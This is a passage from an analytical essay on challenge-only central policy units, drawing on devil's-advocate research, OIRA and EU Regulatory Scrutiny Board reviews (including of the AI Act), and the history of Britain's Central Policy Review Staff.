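Defenders of the bar can reply that the minister's consent may not be entirely free, because it is awkward to turn down a plan from the prime minister's own staff. That concern is fair, but it supports a narrower rule, that no plan should reach cabinet without a minister willing to sponsor it. The unit could still write drafts under that rule. The claim is also least helpful for problems that several ministries share, where central units are most needed, because no single minister answers for them.

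### Who gets to see the draft

Sharing an early draft exposes a plan's weaknesses, the same risk that openness carries in positive coordination. A unit with a rival plan can use the draft to prepare its attack and improve its own paper. Barring the unit from making policy leaves it with no competing paper to improve.

A challenger barred from making policy can still take a draft's weak points to ministers, and the official who wrote the draft may mind an embarrassing cabinet meeting more than losing credit for the plan. People in charge often take even useful criticism badly. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes an experiment by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas at Austin, in which teams of four students had to solve a supply-chain problem. Leaders often reacted negatively to suggestions that their favoured course of action might have problems. Playing devil's advocate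 can also threaten a person's acceptance in the group, according to earlier research summarised in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025).

The unit can reduce a department's fear of sharing drafts by showing it the objections first and taking to ministers only those it can't answer. Departments would then get help and fewer surprises, which would give them good reason to share drafts early. But if the unit settles every objection in private, ministers never hear a challenge. Measuring how much departments hold back from a critic compared with a rival would require evidence from working governments, because groups in laboratory experiments have no drafts to withhold.

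### Critics without an alternative

People usually respond to a critic by asking what she would do instead. A challenge-only unit can't answer this in front of ministers, so they may conclude that the department's plan is the best available. Destler quotes Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, who thought that presidents naturally listen more to "the man who must carry out the decision" than to a "kibitzer". The same reasoning applies to any unit that neither runs programmes nor offers a plan.

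Management researchers have studied a similar contrast since 1969. A devil's advocate only criticizes a plan. In "dialectical inquiry", the critic also presents a counterplan built on different assumptions, which makes her much more like a unit that can propose policy. Cosier, who compared the two methods, considered the counterplan a fundamental difference between them and suggested that groups might get the benefits of examining their assumptions without one.

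Laboratory results mostly support him. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate's critique than with an expert's recommendation alone. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies published over fifty years and found that the experiments favour devil's advocacy, but the case and field studies, conducted inside organisations, support dialectical inquiry.

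This disagreement matters for a challenge-only unit, but the evidence doesn't settle whether a critic needs a counterplan. Most of the people in the field studies were practising managers, who are closer to ministers than the students who made up most of the experiments' participants. But the experiments have better comparisons, because a case study rarely shows what would have happened without the counterplan. Managers who have spent weeks on an exercise also have a reason to think it helped.

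A critic can also leave a group with more viewpoints than it knows how to combine. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 students in groups of four, with twelve groups in each of four conditions. Dissent helped the groups distinguish different perspectives, but it was a separate exercise, in which they went back over their discussion step by step, that helped them combine those perspectives. In government, the committee secretary could take on the job of combining views, so that the unit would not have to offer a compromise of its own.

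### Assigned and sincere dissent

A challenge unit's job is to object, and there is some evidence that people discount objections made for that reason. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, describes two experiments on this in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, participants sat behind partitions in groups of four and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Nemeth's team had chosen a case in which they expected everyone to favour a low sum, and all the participants favoured less than $150,000. The messages that each participant read from the other three were scripted. Two of the three agreed with the participant. The third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for a high sum because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The sincere and the assigned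 dissenter used identical arguments.

Participants who faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the position they already held. If ministers react the same way, objections that a unit raises only because its role requires them could make ministers more confident in a bad plan.

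Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps if the devil's advocate believes what she is saying. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice who typed from a script. In one condition she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had heard the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those in any of the other three conditions. Even the devil's advocate who was known to believe her argument did no better than the other two, apparently because the experimenter had asked her to play the part.

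These findings may count less against a unit whose staff are paid to object than they seem to, because a good challenge unit, unlike Nemeth's devil's advocates, doesn't have to oppose every plan. If it told ministers last month that a plan for hospital software was sound, its warning about the benefits agent gives them information, whereas an objection from someone who always objects gives them very little. Neither experiment included a critic who was free to approve. The experiments also measured what people thought and how many solutions they produced, not whether they made better decisions.

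The scripts gave devil's advocates the same arguments as sincere dissenters, but outside the laboratory devil's advocates have to find their own, which are likely to be weaker. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people who have to argue for something they don't believe can be superficial and unpersuasive. The gap between devil's advocates and sincere dissenters may therefore be wider than Nemeth found. The same paper describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate and improved groups' decisions under the right conditions. The model was presumably not sincere, so sincerity may not always be necessary.

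A later study, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002), used participants who were closer to officials. It put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members initially favoured the same option, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The study tested whether groups would look mainly for information that supported what they already preferred. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did, which fits Nemeth's results even though the task and participants were different.

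Experiments on groups of students provide only limited evidence about ministers and their officials. They can show how people respond to the same argument from different sources, and there is no obvious reason why a minister should be immune to that. But they can't show much about power. George noted this limitation in 1972 when commenting on Joseph Bower's experiment with 58 committees of three Harvard business students each. The committees decided by majority or by unanimity, and nobody had the authority to listen to the argument and decide alone, as a president does. Fjermestad's review found that leadership was still missing from the experiments almost fifty years later. The students also had no departments to defend and no careers that depended on the result.

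Disagreement may be more useful near the top of an organisation. According to *Conflict in intensive care units*, a review of disputes in hospitals, meta-analyses find only a weak overall link between disagreement about a task and a team's performance. The benefits appear mainly in senior teams, in disputes that don't turn personal, and in studies that measure the quality of a particular decision. A cabinet is a senior team, and its disputes sometimes stay impersonal.

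Governments can also neutralise critics by giving them a regular hearing. James Thomson, a former official whose account George calls "insightful and sobering", described how the Johnson administration did this with its doubters over Vietnam. It treated them as its devil's advocates, which let everyone feel that the other side had been represented, and carried on with the war. A unit that ministers consult on every paper and never heed would be in much the same position. The right to draft policy wouldn't necessarily help, because ministers can ignore the unit's plans as well as its objections.

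### Late criticism and missing proposals

Departments resist changes to a finished paper, and the head of government may be reluctant to impose them. Sorensen observed that presidents are slow to overrule a cabinet officer whose pride or prestige is at stake. Money already spent adds to the resistance, because people tend to persist with a losing course after investing in it. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied this tendency in groups of three that divided money between two options over a series of decisions. The tendency fell in groups with both real disagreement among members and a devil's advocate. If this carries over to government, an official critic is most useful when at least one minister already has doubts, because the critic gives that minister arguments to use.

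A unit that makes policy avoids some of this delay because it can start before the department does. A challenge-only unit needs another way to get involved early, such as a right to see the department's assumptions before the minister announces anything. It can then test whether a fraud estimate is realistic long before there is a plan to criticise.

Early access to papers does not help if nobody writes one, as happened with American policy on biological weapons. According to Destler, whom George quotes, only the Army really wanted the weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. Yet the question did not reach the president, because neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. A National Security Study Memorandum, an instruction from the White House to departments to study a subject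 and report back, later helped to bring the question to President Nixon, who renounced the weapons in 1969.

This is encouraging for the challenge-only design, because the centre got the question to the president by asking for a study, without writing the policy itself. But the request had Nixon's authority behind it. If a unit without such backing asked five ministries who should pay to test the benefits agent, each could name someone else.

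## Regulatory review bodies that can send proposals back

Some governments already have a central office whose main job is to examine other bodies' proposals and send back the weak ones. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews federal agencies' draft regulations. In the European Union, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the studies that support the European Commission's legislative proposals. Both come fairly close to being challenge-only units, although both can hold a proposal up and OIRA has also suggested rules of its own. They leave records that outsiders can count, which are good evidence of how often drafts change after a review but much weaker evidence that the changes were improvements.

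### How OIRA reviews a draft rule

Congress often leaves the detail of a law to an agency, which fills it in by writing rules. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, decides what power stations must do to keep their cooling systems from killing fish. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget, reviews these rules on the president's behalf. President Reagan gave it this task in 1981 through an executive order (an instruction from the president to federal agencies). President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 narrowed the review to "significant" rules, such as those likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. According to *Rulemaking* (2003), a study by Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, reviews then fell from 2,000–3,000 a year to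 500–700. OIRA had about 55 staff to do them.

An agency normally submits a rule twice, once before it publishes a proposal for public comment and again before it issues the final version. Each review has roughly five steps:

1. The agency sends OIRA the draft and its supporting analysis, which go to a desk officer.
2. The desk officer checks that the rule fits the law, the president's priorities and the principles of the 1993 order, and that it doesn't conflict with other agencies' policies. If the rule is expensive, she also examines the agency's estimates of costs and benefits.
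3. She consults the budget officials, who have to agree before the review can end, and may send the draft to other agencies that it affects.
4. OIRA and the agency discuss changes, mostly by email and telephone.
5. Within 90 days, OIRA normally either finds the rule consistent with the order or returns it with a letter of explanation. The agency may also withdraw the draft before then.

OIRA's staff told GAO that they neither "approve" nor "disapprove" rules, because Congress gave agencies the power to make them. If an agency and OIRA couldn't agree, the dispute went to the president or, under a 2002 order, the president's chief of staff. Someone other than the challenger made the final decision, as in the challenge-only design. But OIRA differs from George's honest broker because it judges rules partly by the president's priorities. One former head of the office told GAO that the president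 was its chief client.

The 1993 order exempted independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, from the review. In February 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended the review to these agencies, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

### Return letters and prompt letters

A return letter sends a draft back for reconsideration. OIRA lists several possible reasons, including poor analysis, a standard that the analysis doesn't justify, and conflict with the president's policies. The agency may revise the rule and resubmit it, so a return delays a rule without necessarily ending it. By October 2002, agencies had resubmitted 10 of the 22 rules that OIRA had returned since July 2001, and OIRA had cleared all 10.

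How often OIRA returns rules has depended heavily on who ran the office. It returned only seven from 1994 to 2000, and two of its heads from that period told GAO they saw a return as a failure of cooperation. John Graham, who took over in July 2001, considered returns a useful "stick", and OIRA returned 21 of the 415 rules it reviewed in his first eight months. It then returned only 2 of the next 863.

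Under Graham, OIRA said that its earlier effectiveness could be questioned because it had declined to return rules. When its own returns dwindled, it credited better work by agencies and earlier discussions with them. Graham described agencies that waited until the last minute as "rolling the dice". Both explanations for few returns are plausible, so a review body should not be judged by how often it sends proposals back. It may return nothing because nobody takes it seriously, or because agencies fix their drafts before review to satisfy it.

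Return letters can't help when an agency proposes nothing, which is the main weakness of a unit that can only challenge. In September 2001 Graham began publishing prompt letters, which OIRA sends on its own initiative to suggest that an issue deserves an agency's attention. They have no legal force, but agencies are expected to reply within 30 days, according to Ballotpedia's *OIRA prompt letter*.

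| | Return letters | Prompt letters |
|---|---|---|
| What starts them | A draft that the agency has submitted | OIRA's own initiative |
| What the agency must do | Reconsider the rule before going ahead | Nothing in law |
| Number | 27 from July 2001 to January 2009, some covering several rules | 15 from 2001 to 2006 |
| Early results | OIRA had cleared 10 of the first 22 returned rules by October 2002 | GAO names one final rule, one information bulletin and one planned proposal by mid-2003 |

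The best-known success of the prompt letters is the final rule requiring food labels to state the amount of trans fat. But the Food and Drug Administration had already proposed that rule and collected comments on it, so OIRA's letter helped finish work that was under way. In another letter, OIRA asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) only to consider making heart defibrillators in workplaces a priority, which led OSHA to publish a bulletin. In a third, OIRA encouraged a particular crash test for cars, which the road safety agency had already said it intended to adopt. None of these is a clear case of an OIRA request leading an agency to write a good rule on a problem in which it had no interest.

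The letters also varied in how much policy they contained. The defibrillator letter mostly described a problem, but the crash test letter specified a solution, so it is hard to distinguish from a proposal even though the agency could decline it.

Graham later used fewer prompt letters, because agency heads disliked them and his staff persuaded him that a meeting could often achieve the same result. The meeting might be about a draft prompt letter or a draft return letter. Earlier heads of OIRA had made suggestions by telephone, and one of them told GAO that a public letter could embarrass an agency. A count of letters therefore misses many of OIRA's suggestions and objections.

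OIRA found another way to review rules that nobody had submitted. In May 2001 it asked the public to nominate existing rules for change or repeal, and it gave 23 of the 71 nominations high priority. By May 2003 agencies or OIRA had begun to deal with most of them. The Energy Department, for example, replaced a rule that would have made new air conditioners 30% more efficient with one that required 20%. Public nominations could help fix rules that become outdated while a department does nothing, but the results depend on who responds. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, made 44 of the 71 nominations, including 14 of the 23 that OIRA gave high priority. When OIRA asked more broadly in 2002, more than a quarter of the suggestions were for stricter or new rules.

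### What GAO found in 85 rules

OIRA completed 642 reviews from July 2001 to June 2002. About a third of the drafts (214) were unchanged and half (322) were changed. Agencies withdrew 50, OIRA returned 21, and the rest ended another way, for example because a legal deadline cut the review short. OIRA's database counts a draft as "changed" even if the agency only corrected a legal citation. To find out what OIRA itself had done, GAO therefore interviewed officials and examined the files on 85 rules that had been changed, returned or withdrawn. The rules came from nine health, safety or environmental agencies, each with at least five such rules.

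| What happened to the draft | Rules | Rules that OIRA significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Changed during the review | 71 | 17 |
| Returned by OIRA | 9 | 7 |
| Withdrawn by the agency | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 85 | 25 |

Most of the changes were small or had little to do with OIRA. In 34 of the 71 changed rules, the most important change OIRA obtained was a better explanation in the introduction or a request for public comment. In another 20, it suggested only minor edits or none. For instance, it asked the agency that regulates lorries to delete a redundant sentence and correct the number of an executive order.

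The 17 significant changes mostly made rules cheaper or weaker. Fourteen were to EPA rules. In six of these, OIRA's suggestions mainly delayed or removed requirements, and in four they led EPA to add or choose options that were more flexible or less costly for companies. Three more EPA rules, and one on tyre pressure, changed mainly in their estimates of costs and benefits. Changes to two Agriculture Department rules reduced what the government might have to spend on controlling animal diseases, including compensation to owners of destroyed animals.

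GAO says in a heading that OIRA significantly affected about a third of the rules these agencies submitted. That overstates the effect of the formal reviews, because the 85 rules excluded any that passed without change. OIRA significantly affected 20 of the 36 rules from the aviation regulator and EPA's air and water offices, but only 5 of the 49 from the other six. Cost doesn't seem to explain the difference, since OIRA was only slightly more likely to affect the most expensive rules.

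### Changes that leave no record

In other ways GAO's count is too low. Agencies often show OIRA a draft informally before they submit it, and OIRA has said that it has the most influence at this stage, because the agency has not yet committed itself. EPA gave OIRA a draft rule on diesel engines in late October 2001, submitted the rule formally on 10 December and received clearance ten days later. The formal review of a water rule lasted one day. OIRA held that agencies had to disclose only the changes made during formal review, so a draft that OIRA had largely rewritten beforehand could appear in its database as unchanged.

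OIRA argued that disclosing the earlier changes would have a "chilling effect" on its conversations with agencies. GAO found no sign of this where agencies were already disclosing them. That is useful evidence, though it comes from agencies that had chosen to be open. The sharing of early drafts also bears on the claim that departments share more with a body that is not a rival, because it suggests that fear, and not only trust, can lead agencies to share. These agencies showed drafts to OIRA even though it could return their rules and suggest different ones, partly because they feared a return if they waited.

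An agency can also drop a provision before drafting it. Transportation Department officials told GAO in an earlier study that they don't propose certain provisions because they know OIRA will find them unacceptable. This may save time if the provisions are bad, but nobody outside the department, including the president, gets to judge them.

Other agencies looked for ways around the process. A former head of OIRA said the 90-day limit gave agencies a reason to answer OIRA's suggestions late and then ask for approval because time was running out. OIRA's staff said agencies sometimes withdrew rules as a negotiating tactic. OSHA kept records of OIRA's changes out of its public file so that they wouldn't become part of the official record in a lawsuit. Because the review covers only significant rules, an agency that dislikes it also has a reason to describe a measure as minor, or to issue guidance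 instead of a rule.

When GAO looked again in 2009, it found that 10 of the 12 rules it studied had changed during OIRA's review, about half of them in the text of the regulation itself. It also found that OIRA had carried out only one of eight earlier recommendations for making its reviews more transparent.

### Whether the rules got better

OIRA's intervention seems to have changed the costs or benefits, or the agency's estimates of them, in 22 of the 25 rules it significantly affected. The rule on cooling systems at existing power stations illustrates what OIRA tries to do. EPA's draft set one performance standard. OIRA's suggestions lowered the standard and let stations propose measures suited to their own sites. Estimated benefits were slightly lower and estimated costs much lower, so the estimated net benefit rose.

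This was a better rule if the estimates were right, but they were forecasts, and GAO didn't check what happened to the fish. Such forecasts also depend on choices that have little to do with the quality of a draft, such as the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst reduces a future benefit for each year of waiting. Graham pointed out that 1,000 lives saved fifty years from now count as 608 lives today at a rate of 1%, but as only 34 at 7%, the rate the budget office had long recommended. A reviewer who uses the higher rate will tend to find rules against distant harms too expensive, however carefully the agency has written them.

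After faulty tyres caused 271 deaths, the road safety agency drafted a rule that would have made carmakers install a system to warn drivers of underinflated tyres. OIRA returned it in February 2002 because the agency had not shown that it had picked the best option. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Reasserts White House Regulatory Review*, a critical account from an advocacy group, says that Graham also told the agency which option he preferred, a cheaper and less reliable system that the carmakers favoured. If so, he was proposing as well as challenging. The agency improved its analysis and issued a rule that allowed a cheaper system. In *Public Citizen v. Mineta* (2003), a federal appeals court struck that rule down because the cheaper system would often fail to warn drivers. Judging returns by whether the draft changed would therefore count this one as a success despite the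 flawed rule that resulted.

A review body's objections may also come from outside parties. In this case, outsiders, mostly the businesses concerned, had contacted OIRA about 11 of the 25 rules, and in 7 of those at least some of OIRA's suggestions resembled theirs. GAO couldn't tell whether the contacts had influenced OIRA, which might have reached the same view on its own. Still, of the more than 100 meetings OIRA held with outsiders from October 2001 to March 2003, at least 85 were with regulated businesses and 8 involved public interest groups. Some public interest groups had chosen not to ask for meetings because they didn't think OIRA should be making these decisions.

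There is less evidence on coordination, and it is mixed. OIRA returned two aviation rules, on ageing aircraft and on corrosion, partly so that it could consider them together. A central office should notice when rules are related like this. OIRA returned another rule, on aircraft repair stations, because the State Department was concerned about treaties. Aviation officials told GAO that they had already resolved those concerns with the State Department, so the return may have been based on a misunderstanding.

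The most ambitious case was a rule on pollution from diesel machinery, which OIRA and EPA began to develop together in 2002. EPA called this an "unusual collaboration". The arrangement looks a lot like positive coordination, but OIRA achieved it by helping to write the rule.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board and the AI Act

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board has a narrower task than OIRA. In the EU, only the European Commission can in principle propose laws, and its departments, called directorates-general, draft them. If a proposal is likely to have significant effects, the department is supposed to write an impact assessment, a study that compares the consequences of several options. The Board examines a draft of this study, but the commissioners decide on the proposal and its aims, as the European Commission explains.

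The Board's opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After a negative opinion, the department has to revise the study and resubmit it. After two negative opinions, only a vice-president of the Commission can ask the commissioners to go ahead. The Board can therefore delay a proposal but can't block it, and the people who overrule the Board have to do so knowingly.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, went through this process before the Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. The department submitted its study in November 2020. In the first of two opinions, both issued with the proposal, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) was negative and gave three main reasons:

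- The study didn't explain how the Act would fit with other initiatives on AI, especially one on who pays when an AI system causes harm.
- It discussed the legal form of the options but said too little about their content, left some options out, and didn't say why it had rejected others.
- It didn't show how large the costs would be for the systems covered, or whether they would keep small companies out of the market.

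The second objection concerned the law's central provisions. The Board asked why the department had chosen four practices to prohibit, how it had drawn up the list of high-risk systems, and what the alternatives were. It added that "policy makers need to be informed about" such choices before they decide, which fairly describes the purpose of a challenge unit. The Board didn't suggest a fifth practice or a shorter list, so the department could have met the objection in many ways.

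The department resubmitted the study in February 2021, and a month later the Board gave a positive opinion. It noted "substantial changes and significant improvements", and said the department had clarified the content of the options and the links with other initiatives. The revised study put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application at the start and €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The Board still objected that the department hadn't justified these figures or given their sources, so it was hard to tell whether small companies could afford them. It told the department to address this before consulting the rest of the Commission, but didn't require another resubmission.

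The revised study gave no figures for the benefits. It described the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable", and the increase in trust in AI as "not directly quantifiable". The Board didn't object to this in its second opinion, and it may well have been right, since nobody could have given an honest figure. OIRA, by contrast, had returned an EPA rule on water quality partly because it contained no quantitative analysis of costs and benefits.

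The two opinions are good evidence that the study improved, but they provide much less evidence about the law. The Act that the Commission proposed still prohibited four practices, and the Commission could have explained that choice better without changing it. Commissioners who read the second version were probably better informed than if they had read the first, but the opinions can't show whether any of them changed their minds.

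Other digital laws followed a similar path. The Board gave a negative opinion on the study for the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products, partly because the Act's relation to other initiatives was unclear, according to Open Future's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board issues a negative opinion* (2021). Two months later the Board cleared a revised version with reservations. It found the account of the problem and the costs and benefits much better, but the relation to other laws was still a weak point, according to Open Future's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board issues a positive opinion with reservations* (2021). More recently, the Board gave a negative opinion on the study for a law on telecommunications networks, according to its *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act*.

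For both the AI Act and the Data Act, the Board noticed that departments hadn't worked out how their laws fitted together, and it got a clearer account in one of the two cases. This is a modest form of coordination, because a department can accurately describe a conflict between two laws without resolving it. The Board also has limited time for each study. It examined 50 impact assessments and 8 evaluations of existing policy in 2023, according to its *RSB Annual Report 2023*.

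### Proposals that skip the review

The Board can examine a study only if one exists. In 2025 the Commission presented ten "omnibus" packages, each of which amends several laws to reduce the burden on companies. It expects them to save €11.9 billion a year in administrative costs. RegWatchEurope, a network of national bodies that scrutinise regulation, says that the process differed significantly from the ordinary one from the start, including in how the Commission applied its own rules on preparing laws. Even so, the Board did examine a study for an omnibus on taxation, and its *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation* called for substantial improvements.

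Civil society organisations complained about the first package, which weakened companies' duties to check their suppliers for harm to people and the environment, and about earlier proposals on migrant smuggling and farming. The Commission had called all three urgent and had written no impact assessment for any of them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), the Commission had interpreted urgency broadly, failed to justify it properly to the public and kept poor records of its exemptions.

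The Commission replied that its rules on preparing laws are a set of non-binding tools that allow exceptions in urgent cases. It's true that some proposals can't wait for a study. The farming proposal came during large protests across Europe and became law within two months. But the Commission itself decided when its work was too urgent to check. The summary of evidence that replaces a study can also come too late to be useful. The complainants said the Commission published the one for the farming proposal seven months after the law had passed.

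The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission define urgency and set up a procedure for urgent proposals that still relies on evidence and consultation. She can't annul a law. EU governments gave final approval to the first omnibus three months after her November 2025 finding, according to ARC2020's *EU's Simplification Saga Set to Continue Despite Legal Warnings*. She closed the cases in June 2026.

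Her inquiry didn't cover the Digital Omnibus, the 2025 package that included amendments to the AI Act. The Board had held up the original Act in 2020 because the department hadn't set out its options. For the 2025 amendments, the Commission published a staff working document but did not carry out a full impact assessment, so the Board had no assessment to send back.

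## The Central Policy Review Staff, 1971–1983

OIRA and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board examine documents that other bodies have to send them. The Central Policy Review Staff (CPRS), better known as the Think Tank, worked much closer to the decision. The British prime minister Edward Heath set it up in the Cabinet Office in 1971, and it could comment on a department's plans to the ministers who were about to decide on them. It served four prime ministers until Margaret Thatcher closed it in 1983. The CPRS also made its own proposals, some of them startling, so its history isn't a clean test of a unit that only challenges. It does give some idea of how ministers respond to each kind of work, and the proposals caused the staff far more public trouble than the criticism did.

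### The promises of 1970

Heath's government announced the staff in October 1970, in paragraphs 44–48 of a White Paper (a formal statement of policy) called *The Reorganisation of Central Government*. According to The Critic, the government promised "better analysis of policy" and more clarity about its objectives, priorities and strategy. The White Paper was the staff's only formal guide. The National Archives' *Central Policy Review Staff* explains that the staff had no legal basis or terms of reference, and that its first head, the scientist Lord Rothschild, largely decided what it did.

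Two different ideas lay behind the new staff. The historian Jon Davis's *Prime ministers & Civil Service reform 1960-74* says that Heath's advisers had planned a unit to compare rival spending programmes, while officials in Whitehall increasingly wanted analysts for difficult problems that involved several departments. The staff mostly followed the officials' idea.

Earl Jellicoe, a minister at the Civil Service Department, explained the plan to the House of Lords on 10 November (Hansard, 1970). He said that a minister has a whole department to help with her own subject but very little help when cabinet discusses somebody else's. He thought this was one of the main reasons why so many big decisions of the previous decade had been "rather hit or miss affairs". Ministers, he said, had decided too hastily or not at all, and had often lost options without realising they had them.

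Jellicoe also gave assurances that the staff would not act like another department, imposing its views on the rest, and that it would not take decisions away from ministers or belong to the prime minister. Some critics had compared it to Lord Cherwell, whose influence had rested on his personal relationship with Winston Churchill, and Jellicoe called the comparison absurd. A week earlier, as Hansard records, William Whitelaw had told the House of Commons that the staff would work "with and through Departments" and would not substitute its own central view for theirs.

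Under these assurances the staff couldn't overrule departments, but it could still make proposals to them, and nobody in the government had promised a unit that would only challenge. Whitelaw himself wanted it to help develop the government's strategy. Two days after his speech, the Labour politician Anthony Crosland pointed out that the White Paper listed defining strategic objectives as the staff's first task, and asked why Heath was giving that job to "a small group of officials headed by a Labour Peer". According to Hansard, Heath answered that the cabinet laid down political objectives and the staff would set its own objectives within them.

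### An unanswered question

Jellicoe told the Lords that the staff would report "to Ministers collectively". Rothschild would be responsible to Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, but Jellicoe said that Rothschild would also sometimes report directly to ministers collectively or to the prime minister, under guidelines the government had yet to work out. A former Labour minister interrupted to ask what reporting to ministers collectively meant. Jellicoe replied that he couldn't be more precise without revealing how cabinet committees worked, which by convention was secret, and offered to discuss it in private. The Labour peer objected that a unit can't report to ministers collectively "in the abstract". Jellicoe conceded that the peer had a point and promised to take advice on whether he could say more.

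The phrase could cover arrangements that would have produced quite different units. If Rothschild sent every note to the whole cabinet, the minister he criticised would read it at the same time as her rivals. If he reported mainly to the prime minister, as the cabinet's chairman, the minister might first hear of the criticism from the prime minister.

In his own speech, the Labour peer asked who would argue for the staff's analysis in cabinet if departments disagreed with it. The CPRS had no minister to defend its papers, as departments did. He feared that officials would settle these disputes outside cabinet, where ministers had less influence. He also doubted that there were enough skilled people for the work, since a serious comparison of, say, education with roads takes a lot of analysis.

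Later answers didn't make things much clearer. In January 1971 an MP asked which parts of economic policy the staff would review. Reginald Maudling, answering for the prime minister, replied, "Those which Ministers will be reviewing collectively" (Hansard, 1971). In 1973 a Conservative MP asked Heath to appoint a minister with sole responsibility for the staff. Heath refused, saying that it served the whole government and worked for ministers collectively (Hansard, 1973). That was consistent with Jellicoe's assurances, but it left the staff without a minister to speak for it in cabinet. Davis thinks the prime minister controlled it in practice.

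### Briefs, strategy reviews and long studies

Rothschild chose the first members himself. According to the National Archives, about half of them came from the civil service and the rest from business, universities and consultancies. The staff had a basic strength of about twenty and at various times included a sociologist, a political scientist, a demographer and a biologist. Kenneth Berrill, an academic economist, succeeded Rothschild in 1974, and Robin Ibbs, a board member of the chemicals company ICI, took over in 1980. John Sparrow was the last head.

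William Plowden (1997), a member from 1971 to 1977, wrote in *Teaching the government to think* that the staff tried to think about the longer term, look at problems that fell between departments, and tease out the hidden agendas and unintended consequences of departments' proposals, and that it occasionally dared to "think the unthinkable". Teasing out a hidden agenda is challenge in the strict sense, whereas thinking the unthinkable usually means having an idea of one's own.

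The staff's main kinds of work differed in the same way.

| Kind of work | What ministers received | Challenge or origination |
|---|---|---|
| Collective brief | A short note on another department's paper | Challenge |
| Strategy review | An assessment of how well the government's policies served its aims | Mostly challenge, with some advice on priorities |
| Early warning | Notice of problems that might arise later | Neither, if it only named the problem |
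| Long study | A report, often with recommendations | Usually origination |

The collective brief comes closest to what a challenge-only unit would produce. If such a unit had existed when the benefits department proposed its AI agent, it might have asked in its brief whether a clerk with several hundred drafts a day would really read them, and how much the department would save if she did. Ministers could have raised these questions in the meeting without knowing anything about AI. The unit wouldn't have needed to propose another plan, and the benefits minister could have replied immediately.

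Early warning was meant to identify problems that no department had yet brought to cabinet, which a unit limited to criticising proposals would never see. According to a London Review of Books review of *Inside the Think Tank* (1988), by former staff members Tessa Blackstone and Plowden, the Treasury considered most topics too sensitive to discuss even as hypothetical possibilities, and Heath seems to have found the exercise depressing. The government gave it up in 1972. This is a discouraging precedent because the exercise ended even though the staff had a sympathetic prime minister and naming a future problem did not commit anyone to act on it.

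Heath also restricted what the staff could look at. He told MPs in 1970 that budgetary matters would stay with the Treasury, and that the government and the Cabinet secretariat would choose the staff's projects. In 1973 he added that the staff should work on an individual project only if a minister asked it to because the project involved more than one department. Limiting a staff of twenty to projects that involve several departments is sensible, but requiring a minister's request meant that this part of its work could not address problems no minister had noticed.

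### The Concorde figures

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain was building with France, was a good subject for a collective brief. One ministry was responsible for the aircraft, the Treasury was paying for it, and the Foreign Office had to deal with the French. In November 1970 Denis Healey asked Heath to refer the project to the new unit before the government took a final decision, but Heath wouldn't commit himself.

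The following August an MP asked in the Commons whether the staff had examined Concorde and concluded that each aircraft would cost £21 million and need a subsidy of £12 million. David Howell, the minister who answered, dismissed this as "pure speculation" and said that the staff gave its advice to ministers (Hansard, 1971).

If the figures were right, airlines would have been paying about £9 million for each Concorde, less than half of what it cost to build. A ministry that wants to finish an aircraft has little reason to present it to its colleagues that way. A brief that did so would have left the decision with them, but they would have been deciding whether jobs, prestige and good relations with France were worth losing £12 million on each one, rather than whether Concorde was a fine aircraft.

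The government carried on, and Concorde entered service in 1976. That doesn't prove that any advice failed. Britain was negotiating to join the European Community, and a minister could have accepted the £12 million figure and still thought a quarrel with France would be worse. If challenge is meant to make sure that ministers know what a decision will cost, the only real test is whether they knew, and in 1971 nobody outside the government could find out.

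This secrecy probably made it easier for the staff to be frank, but it also meant that the public could judge the CPRS only by what it published. Hansard (1983) lists thirteen published reports, none from before 1974, on subjects ranging from energy conservation and the car industry to vandalism and cashless pay. The list doesn't include the collective briefs, the work that best fits the idea of challenge, so the public couldn't weigh them against the more controversial studies.

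### The review of overseas representation

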